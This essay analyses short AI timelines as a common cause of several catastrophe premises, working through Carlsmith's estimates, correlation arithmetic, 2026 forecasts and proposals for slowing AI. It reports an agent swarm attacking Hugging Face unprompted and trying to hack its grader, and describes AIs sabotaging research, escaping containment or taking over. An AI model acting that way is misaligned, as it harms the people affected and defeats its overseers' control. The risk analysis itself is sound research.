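# Short AI timelines as a shared cause of several AI catastrophe risks

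## Timelines, catastrophe premises and common causes

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Most forecasters have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary, though, and some prefer a narrower marker, such as when AI can do all AI research by itself. Loosely, a short timeline means arrival by about 2030, and a long one means the 2040s or later.

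Timelines also bear on a second debate, about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. The argument for worry has four premises: people build very capable systems, some of those systems pursue goals their developers never intended, the developers release them anyway, and nobody fixes the problem afterward. The catastrophe follows only if all four are true. Multiplying the probabilities of several uncertain premises gives a small probability of catastrophe, which is reassuring.

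An AI catastrophe may require several premises to be true, but how reassuring that is depends on how the premises are related. If powerful AI arrives soon, researchers who work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and checking that they do) will have had little time to finish. Regulators and outside evaluators will have had little time to prepare, and everyone else will have had little time to learn from early mishaps. The arrival date would then be a common cause, a single factor that raises the probability of several premises together. People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about whether the arrival date is a common cause, and about whether it makes each premise more or less likely.

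### Six premises, one of them a date

Joseph Carlsmith set out the argument premise by premise, with a probability on each, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. The report focuses on what he called APS systems, which have advanced capability (outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion), agentic planning (making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives) and strategic awareness (having a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would lead to). He worries about systems that would seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, on inputs they would actually meet in use. For his purposes, a system that would misbehave only in circumstances that never come up is safe enough.

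Each probability below is Carlsmith's estimate that a premise holds, given all the premises above it. The last column lists the parts of his reasoning that involve time.

| Premise, "by 2070" | Probability | Where time enters |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | The premise is a forecast of a date |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Nowhere |
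| Systems that are safe in use are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | He remarks that 50 years is a long time to make progress |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | He expects smaller failures beforehand, so people must have responded badly to them |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | He finds this less certain if capabilities rise slowly |
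| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically cuts the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | Nowhere |

The product is 5.1 percent, which Carlsmith rounded to about 5 percent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. He asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers. Low-end and high-end values for the premises gave him totals from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

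Carlsmith's first premise is a timeline forecast with a deadline of 2070. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches his premises to its own list of claims, puts this one under "Timelines". Carlsmith said that his 65 percent came from his own view of the trajectory of AI progress, which his report does not discuss, and he invited readers with other forecasts to substitute their own. Someone who is now certain that APS systems will exist well before 2070 can replace 65 percent with 100 and get 7.9 percent instead of 5.1.

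That substitution is too quick. The timelines premise is true whether the systems arrive in 2027 or in 2069, so the 40 percent for the alignment premise has to be a kind of average over every arrival date in between. Carlsmith's remark about 50 years applies to that average. A reader who learns that the systems will arrive in 2027 knows that those 50 years won't be available, and should reconsider every premise whose probability depended on them. If, purely for illustration, the early date raises the alignment, damage and disempowerment premises by a quarter each, to 50, 81 and 50 percent, the total rises to about 15 percent, nearly double the result of the simple substitution, because the increases multiply.

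Carlsmith said that the main arguments do not depend on the systems arriving in any particular period. He is right that the premises together imply a catastrophe whatever the date, but the date may well affect how probable those premises are.

### What a common cause does to the arithmetic

As an invented example, suppose that a catastrophe requires three things: alignment work fails, outside checks miss the failure, and nobody corrects it in time. Suppose also that short and long timelines are equally likely, and that the three premises are independent given either timeline, so one can multiply their probabilities within each timeline.

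| | Short timeline | Long timeline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment work fails | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Outside checks miss it | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Nobody corrects it in time | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| All three | 0.336 | 0.048 | 0.192 |

Multiplying the average probabilities of the three premises gives 0.6 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.149. The true joint probability is 0.192, the average of the products for the two worlds, 0.336 and 0.048. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because it treats the premises as independent, as if alignment could fail in the short-timeline world while the checks miss the failure in the long-timeline world. There is only one actual world, and all three premises are more likely if its timeline is short.

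Multiplying the probabilities still gives the right answer if each one is conditional on the earlier premises, as in Carlsmith's notation. The chance that alignment work fails is 0.6. Failure is twice as likely in the short world, so learning that it happened raises the probability of the short world from one half to two thirds. The chance that the checks miss the problem is then (2/3 × 0.7) + (1/3 × 0.4) = 0.6, up from the 0.55 average. Learning that the checks missed it too raises the probability of the short world to seven ninths, which raises the chance that nobody corrects the problem from 0.45 to 0.533. The product, 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.533 = 0.192, is correct without a separate term for timelines because the conditional probabilities already account for them.

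People have to estimate those conditional probabilities, and they are bad at it. Carlsmith listed this among the possible biases in his method. He noted that it may be hard to properly imagine that the earlier premises have turned out true, so "the premises may get treated as less correlated than they are". As a partial remedy, he recast the argument with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. That agreement is weak evidence, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions, and he doubted that the exercise did much to remove the bias. He also noted that the method failed to capture some kinds of correlation when he sampled from ranges for each premise.

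So far the date has shifted every premise in the same direction. Suppose instead that people correct mistakes better in the short world, so that the chance of nobody correcting the problem is 0.3 there and 0.6 in the long world. This could happen if, for instance, waiting lets spare computing power accumulate (a compute overhang) and so makes a later arrival more abrupt. The average for that premise is still 0.45 and the product of the averages is still 0.149, but the true joint probability is the average of 0.168 and 0.096, or 0.132. Multiplying the averages would therefore overstate the danger in this case.

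For any pair of premises the rule is short. Let *p* be the probability of a short timeline, let the first premise have probability *a* in the short world and *a′* in the long one, and let the second have *b* and *b′*. The true joint probability exceeds the product of the averages by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *a′*)(*b* − *b′*).

For alignment failing and the checks missing it, the excess is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.03, the difference between 0.36 and 0.33. The excess is positive if an early date makes both premises more likely, negative if it makes one more likely and the other less likely, and zero if it doesn't affect one of them. The claim that short timelines are a common cause is therefore incomplete until someone specifies whether they make each premise more or less likely.

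Short timelines can make one premise less likely and still make catastrophe more likely. In the reversed case, the probability of catastrophe is 0.168 in the short world and 0.096 in the long one, because the other two premises both hold with probability 0.56 in the short world and 0.16 in the long one. The long world would be more dangerous only if its chance of nobody correcting the problem were more than 3.5 times that of the short world.

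The correction raises the total only modestly, from 0.149 to 0.192, and may not be worth the trouble given how uncertain the inputs are in any real case. The difference between short and long timelines matters more. In the original example, the catastrophe is seven times as likely under a short timeline as under a long one, and some forecasters do give separate odds of catastrophe for each. With a difference that large, evidence about timelines is also evidence about risk. If the probability of a short timeline rises from 50 to 90 percent, the joint probability rises from 0.192 to 0.307. With the one link reversed, the same change raises it only from 0.132 to 0.161.

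Risk analysts have a standard way to draw all this. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used a fault tree, the diagram with which nuclear engineers trace how separate faults combine into an accident. At the top stands a catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans. Beneath it are six conditions that must all be in place:

- superintelligence is possible by way of AI that improves itself;
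- somebody builds an AI able to start the process;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make its goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

None of the six includes a date, and Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain.

A fault tree by itself shows which conditions must combine, but not what makes them likely to occur together. For that, Barrett and Baum added an influence diagram, in which arrows run from each event to whatever it affects. AI's arrival date would enter such a diagram as one box with arrows to several of the six conditions. They already imply one such arrow when they suggest that enhanced human abilities might help people keep up with AI, but note that the necessary technology may not exist before the self-improving AI does.

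### Arrival, takeoff, and the reason for a delay

People often use "short timelines" to express two different fears, that powerful AI will come early and that it will come suddenly. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability, and its length is separate from its start date. One person could expect AI to automate AI research in 2028 but take another ten years to far exceed human ability, while another could expect a takeoff to start no earlier than 2045 and finish within six months.

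Some reasons people give for fearing short timelines are really reasons to fear a fast takeoff. When Carlsmith discussed how society might fail to correct its mistakes, he singled out cases where AI capabilities escalate very rapidly, for example because AI increasingly does the work of improving AI. He argued that rapid escalation gives the world less time to gain experience with alignment failures and put remedies in place, causes more general upheaval, and may turn a lead of a few months into a larger absolute advantage over competitors. These effects would be as bad in 2060 as in 2027, so the date matters to them only to the extent that an earlier takeoff also tends to be a faster one.

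Forecasters who model AI development make separate estimates of when advanced AI will arrive and how long takeoff will last. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published by the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The update separately estimates the time from that coder to an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It moved the arrival dates slightly closer but made the modeled takeoff somewhat slower, because the model now allows for the training that a new system needs before it benefits from better software. Halstead's own forecast reflects wide uncertainty about takeoff. In different runs of the model, he capped its length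 at two, five or ten years, or not at all, and in a quarter of the runs he set a minimum of six months.

The arrival date of advanced AI and the speed of takeoff are still probably linked. Evidence that AI already speeds up AI research is a reason to expect an earlier arrival and some reason to expect a faster takeoff, because the same feedback drives both.

A second distinction is why AGI arrives late. Suppose it arrives in 2045. One possible reason is that the problem was hard. Researchers ran into obstacles in the 2020s, and the method that finally worked may look nothing like the systems that alignment researchers spent those decades studying. Another is that companies and governments knew roughly how to build AGI by 2030 and deliberately held back. In that case, researchers would have had fifteen years with systems close to the dangerous kind, and governments would have shown that they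 can agree on something difficult, but they would also know that anyone who broke the agreement could build AGI quickly. There is no reason to expect the premises to have the same probabilities in both cases, even though the arrival date is the same.

If people who expect capable AI to arrive late also expect less danger, the later date might itself reduce the danger by allowing more time, or something else might cause both. For example, if capable AI turns out to be simple to build, it will come early, and it may also come suddenly and to many builders at once. A law that delayed it by ten years would not make it any harder to build. Whether the date is a cause or only shares one with the danger therefore matters most to anyone who hopes to lower the risk by slowing AI development. Barrett and Baum's diagrams can represent this distinction because they use separate symbols for events that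 simply happen and decisions that somebody makes. A date that depends on the problem's difficulty would count as an event, and a deliberate delay as a decision. The correlation that forecasters see when difficulty sets the date may not hold when someone deliberately delays it.

Until recently, published forecasts were unclear about whether their dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. The AI Futures Project conceded in August 2026 that it had been unclear, because its supplementary material implied that its dates did, while some of the forecasters had been assuming the opposite. Its dates are now forecasts of when each milestone would come if everyone went as fast as is technically feasible.

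### Current forecasts

Forecasts shortened sharply in November 2026 because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had given it unusual access. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

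Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Their extrapolations, using several methods, gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

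In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder, a lesser milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher went from around 2030 to 2027 in the November revision alone. Before the METR report, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration it now infers. An error that large means something in the model was wrong, and Lifland and colleagues say they have not reached strong conclusions about what.

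Outsiders also cannot check the main evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but put the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He also worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

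Larger pools of forecasters have given later dates, though the most recent figures at hand predate METR's report. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of prediction) said 2047. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the July 2026 figures were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The gap between 2027 and 2050 exists partly because the groups disagree about how soon AI will advance and partly because they are predicting different milestones.

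Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. This is a reason to discount the 2047 and 2050 medians, but not to adopt the leaders' dates, because a group can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right about how long the last stretch will take.

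Some data from inside AI companies suggests slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam cites OpenAI and Google data on the tasks their staff give to AI, with task length measured by the hours a person would need. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could finish 80 percent of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's benchmark had implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a machine can grade. He uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released comparably detailed figures, whereas METR's report covers only Anthropic. The two sides are therefore partly looking at different companies, and either could be right about what it studied.

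The November dates also depend on nobody deliberately slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

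## The view that short timelines raise several risks at once

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signers thought that society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

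Two developments convinced Amodei (2026) to call for pacing frontier AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them.

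The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed case for delay. Its arguments and Amodei's fit into three causal chains, each of which makes a different premise of the catastrophe argument more likely.

### Agents arrive before alignment research is ready

Companies want AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own, partly because agents speed up the companies' own research. Better agents help produce the next generation sooner. Alignment researchers mostly study existing models, so shorter gaps between generations give them less time to learn how one model misbehaves before a company trains a stronger one. Companies eventually have very capable agents whose goals they can't verify, which makes it more likely that some systems pursue goals their developers never intended. Carlsmith's alignment premise concerns this risk.

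Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. He believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if they spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for testing, for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and for running AI development more carefully. Some failures have ordinary causes that careful people can catch. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei blamed Anthropic's own, milder incidents partly on imperfect filtering of broken training environments.

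Amodei doesn't estimate how much a year would help, and he doesn't think extra time is always useful. When others called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models of the day couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent. He thought studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this account, extra time is valuable when researchers can spend it with models close to the dangerous kind.

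### Outside checks and laws fall behind

Even if a company can't tell whether its model is safe, outsiders might stop the release. Evaluators would need access to the model, tests that match its abilities and time to interpret the results, while legislators would have to understand the problem and pass a law. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. If a stronger model arrives before evaluators and legislators finish, their tests and laws will be designed for older systems. The company then decides alone whether to release the new model, which makes the release of a misaligned system more likely.

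A company has strong reasons not to wait. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes how each week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Kokotajlo once asked about a hundred people, some 40 percent of them from frontier AI companies, how far ahead the first company to fully automate its AI research would be, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that the typical answer was a lead of about three months, and that the company would give up a third of it. A show of hands is weak evidence, but if the guess is right, a company would voluntarily spend about one month on whatever alignment work and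 testing remained.

Amodei's remedy begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders with desks, badges and company computers who could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Infobae observed that it lets others verify what the company does but doesn't slow development. The steps that would slow development depend on others. Companies in democratic countries would have to agree on limits, which would require an antitrust exemption, and democratic governments would have to negotiate with authoritarian ones.

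In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include audited tests, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI could improve itself, though Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by then the companies were letting evaluators in without giving them the full access they had promised.

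### Mistakes come to light too late

People usually make a technology safer by finding the causes of accidents and fixing them before the next version can do more harm. That stops working when a stronger system with the same flaw arrives before the fix.

The Hugging Face attack did little damage, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a much more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The timetable is his conjecture.

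The problem gets worse once AI does the AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that AIs could become able to sabotage that research and align the next model to themselves. A flawed model would then deliberately pass its flaw to its successor, and at some point people would lose the ability to correct the models. The same work suggests some early signs of that point, such as a chief executive who can no longer turn off the company's own data center or a government that can no longer shut down AI companies.

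All three chains depend on how fast capability rises, as does Carlsmith's worry about rapid escalation, so short timelines matter mainly to the extent that they bring a faster takeoff.

### Why Plan A waits until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by ten years. Its six authors think superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. They recommend this course, which they call "Plan A", but do not predict that anyone will follow it.

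Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the text, describes how the plan would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find existing ones and move them into data centers that each side can inspect. Inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, by the plan's estimate. From the early 2030s both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate, and in the mid-2030s they would hold it at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs would then work on alignment inside secure data centers, where guards, monitoring and restricted connections would keep them from escaping even if they wanted to.

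The long hold would affect all three chains. Alignment researchers would have capable AI assistants and years to use them, inspectors would have a fixed target, and people could find mistakes in systems that were still weak enough to contain. Whether AIs that people don't fully trust can do good alignment research is a separate question.

Alexander also explains why the governments shouldn't wait much longer than that. Treaties break down. New START, the last US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that hid the missing 1.5 percent of chips might use them to build a decisively powerful AI in somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so dangerous training may eventually need only the hardware of a university laboratory, which inspectors could not reliably find. The risk from nuclear war,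 engineered pandemics and other dangers also accumulates over time. These are reasons to finish within a decade or two, but none is specific to 2040. Alexander says that superintelligence follows so soon after governments hand the most dangerous powers to aligned AIs partly for the sake of the story. If those AIs said they needed until 2100, he would let them have that time.

The authors also sketch a Plan S, which Timewell, a website that summarized the scenario, describes as an indefinite halt. People would have to prepare, for as long as it takes, without the AIs that Plan A relies on to solve alignment, which are as good as the best human experts. In the online discussion after the release, one advocate of a longer delay suggested using the time to raise human intelligence. One of the authors replied that doing this for most people would take at least about 40 years, but called Plan S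 a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A.

The most fundamental objection in that discussion is that ideas are harder to inspect than chips. A critic argued that as long as researchers can publish freely, someone will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and controlling the large data centers would then achieve little. He wanted governments to restrict the teaching and publication of advanced AI methods, as the US government did with military radar.

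Defenders of the plan replied that it already includes significant measures to slow algorithmic progress. One of its authors conceded that tighter restrictions would have some benefits, but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety claims. He was open to them if there was enough political will. Another participant pointed out a flaw in the critic's remedy, which would place Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Both governments would learn of the dangerous algorithm, and each could run it in secret. The participants did not establish how likely such an algorithm is to appear before 2040. If it is likely, a ten-year delay would help much less than the plan's authors hope.

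### Four ways to slow down

Plan A needs China's agreement. Soon after the open letter, the AI Futures Project proposed four measures that the US government could impose on US companies. The figures are the project's suggestions.

| Option | Rule | Weakness the group concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies use all their computing power to run existing models for customers | They could generate training data beforehand, and their human researchers would keep making models cheaper to run |
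| Compute minimums | At least 70 percent of computing power serves customers and 25 percent goes to safety research that the company publishes | Most of the time gained comes at low capability |
| Lag | Companies do AI research only with AIs that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must judge which activity counts as AI research |
| Monthly risk cap | Independent assessors estimate each company's existential risk, which must stay below a limit such as 1 percent a month | Assessors can be wrong, companies will press them, and a government could abuse the system |

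The pause is a stopgap, after which the group would choose either the minimums or the lag. It would eventually move to the risk cap, which it considers the best option if done competently. The second option includes a publication rule because safety research is hard to tell from work that makes AI more capable. Under that rule, a company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the results with every rival.

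A more serious problem with compute minimums is that they provide most of their extra time early in a takeoff, when it is least useful because models are less dangerous and less able to help with alignment research. Later, haste is riskier, and smarter AIs could contribute to alignment and governance during each extra month. In the group's modeling, the nine-month lag allows faster progress than the minimums at low capability and slower progress at high capability, which is closer to what the group wants.

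To show how the risk cap might work, the group imagined a takeoff that lasts 1.5 years at full speed, counted from the automated coder to AI that dominates top human experts. The imagined assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent. If companies had to keep making safety cases (structured arguments that their work is safe enough), the figure would fall to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. The numbers are judgments rather than measured quantities, so any formal model calibrated to them is uncertain too. The 35-point drop would not come from extra time alone, since safety cases would also push companies toward safer designs and closer monitoring.

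With three leading companies, the group says, 40 percent averages out to roughly 1 percent a month for each company. It calls this threshold enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. Under a monthly cap, total risk also grows with time. If each of three companies ran an independent 1 percent risk every month, the total would reach 40 percent after about 17 months and 60 percent after 30. A slower takeoff is safer only if the monthly risk falls enough to more than offset the additional months.

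Slowing the United States alone would also gain a year at most. The group estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. An international agreement could gain years or even decades.

The group is confident that aggressive slowing makes sense once the automated coder is close, which its members then expected between 2027 and 2030. Some members think slowing today would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or only weakly good. Slowing now would delay the automated coder more than it would lengthen the takeoff, and whether that helps or hurts depends on which capability levels carry most of the danger.

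## The view that an early and gradual arrival is safer

The case for delay rests partly on the idea that extra time is worth most late in AI development, when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous kind. Some people argue from the same idea that AI companies should reach this late stage soon, while few rivals are close enough to rush them through it. On this view, an early date leaves alignment researchers less time but makes other premises of the catastrophe argument less likely to be true, because the dangerous period goes more slowly.

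### The safest of four combinations

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that AGI could come soon or late, and that the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. He said many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff. He expected an early date to make coordination easier and to leave less of a compute overhang, which would make a slow takeoff more likely. He thought a slow takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

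Elsewhere in the OpenAI essay, Altman wrote that he wanted a gradual transition because it would give people time to understand AI, adapt the economy and pass regulation, and because OpenAI could learn from releasing weaker systems first. He added that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But he expected the final stages to go fairly quickly even if the transition started slowly, and he thought developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

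OpenAI's position in 2026 only partly matches this view. The company still prefers gradual progress, but its leaders now talk much more about slowing down. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set out a plan for the company in *Built for broad benefit*. They proposed an international organization that could slow frontier development when needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. By September, Altman expected that companies like his would have to slow their releases so that controls could catch up with capability, as Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reported.

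The claim that an early arrival is safer no longer appears in the case that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes for moving fast. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the strongest argument he sees for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI. He also wrote that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI) because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He stressed that this doesn't make a great acceleration right for the field as a whole, and he believes no company can responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

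Both reasons could hold even if an early start did not slow the takeoff. Pachocki expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones if development continues on its current path. In 2023 Altman hoped that an early start would help make the takeoff slow, but by 2026 he and Pachocki were asking for institutions that could impose a slow takeoff.

### The argument in steps

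Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, tried to write down the strongest version of OpenAI's original reasoning. Neither worked at OpenAI or fully accepted the argument, but they found it stronger than they had expected. It assumes a takeoff that is both slow and continuous, meaning that capability rises without sudden jumps. The argument runs roughly as follows.

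1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast one with jumps. Governments and the public have time to respond, and developers can use each generation of AI to help align the next.
2. Such a takeoff is likelier if AGI comes early. Only a few companies are at the frontier, most of them take AI risk seriously, and training needs so much computing power that outsiders can tell who is doing it. Less spare computing power exists to cause a jump.
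3. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Researchers can experiment on very powerful systems, legislators can respond to a technology they have seen in use, and people can adapt to AI by living with it.
4. Giving up months before takeoff in exchange for more months during it can therefore pay.

They added that people must also be able to survive such a takeoff, which an early start doesn't guarantee. They hoped that companies would slow down together once a test revealed a dangerous capability, and that AI assistants would help with alignment. They said they understood this part least, because it depends mostly on how hard alignment is.

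The argument depends on step 2, the claim that an early start makes a slow takeoff likelier. Hadshar and Lintz accept that a later start would be better if the takeoff were just as slow, because people would be more prepared.

Suppose that an early arrival of AGI removes *M* months of preparation and lengthens the takeoff by *m* months, and that a month during takeoff is worth *v* months before it. The early arrival is a net benefit only if *v* × *m* is greater than *M*. In a hypothetical case where AGI arrives five years sooner and the takeoff lasts twelve months instead of six, *M* is 60 and *m* is 6, so a month of takeoff must be worth more than ten months of preparation. One commenter on the post put the value for alignment research at about ten, which would make the gain and loss about equal. If an early start doesn't lengthen the takeoff at all, *m* is zero and the early arrival is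 a net loss for any value of *v*.

A shorter pause may lose less takeoff time for each month it gains. Another commenter guessed that a six-month pause would shorten the later takeoff by about three months, because hardware would keep improving in the meantime. At that rate, a pause does harm if a month of takeoff is worth more than two months now. The guess depends on hardware and algorithms contributing about equally to progress, and on nobody restricting the supply of chips during the pause.

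Some of the reasons Hadshar and Lintz gave for easy coordination hold up better than others. Many AI company employees signed the July 2026 open letter, which is evidence that concern about the risks is still common inside those companies. But in 2023 the frontier companies were all Western. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is now only months behind, so an agreement among Western companies alone would gain little time.

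### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a related conclusion with a different argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who could die in surgery but will die of the disease without it. Waiting for a better surgeon makes the operation safer, but the patient may die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging. In his view, any delay should come when each month of waiting adds the most safety.

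Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI becomes possible. Before then, researchers can work on theory and on weaker systems, but they don't know the exact design of the system that will matter. Once they have that system, they can run it in confinement, look for the ways it fails and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls this burst of progress a "safety windfall". He suggests that the fastest gains might last weeks or months and that another year or so of good progress might follow, after which researchers would have solved most of the easier problems.

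His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to AGI capability, then pause briefly once they have the real system before deploying it at scale. In his models, the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are now alive, leaving out the generations that would never exist if humanity died out. He notes that his earlier work, which did count them, found that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. Olle Häggström, who writes on the ethics of advanced AI, objected to this choice in *Full speed ahead!* because many people, including him, care about future generations. He also argued that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, a question Bostrom doesn't discuss. Häggström dreads the paper reaching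 policymakers who take it literally. Bostrom says that his analysis implies no particular policy, because nobody fully controls the timing, but a commenter on the forum version of the paper expected people to quote the slogan in favor of acceleration anyway.

Bostrom's argument doesn't show that an early arrival is less dangerous. He assumes that safety work done before AGI also lowers the risk, so in his account a later arrival means a safer launch. He favors speed because people die while they wait. His argument supports the claim that a month of safety work is worth more with the real system than without it, but not the claim that an early start makes the takeoff slower.

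Bostrom comes closer to that second claim when he lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, work might move to less careful countries or into military programs, or a pause might end with so much unused hardware and so many untried algorithms that progress becomes explosive. These dangers come from a badly run pause and would not apply to an AGI that came late because it was hard to build, except that chips would pile up in that case too.

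Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the front-runner uses its own lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks these leads are now a few months long. If Kokotajlo's informal poll is right and the leading company would give up about one month of its lead, it would get only part of the windfall before moving on.

### Who holds the pace

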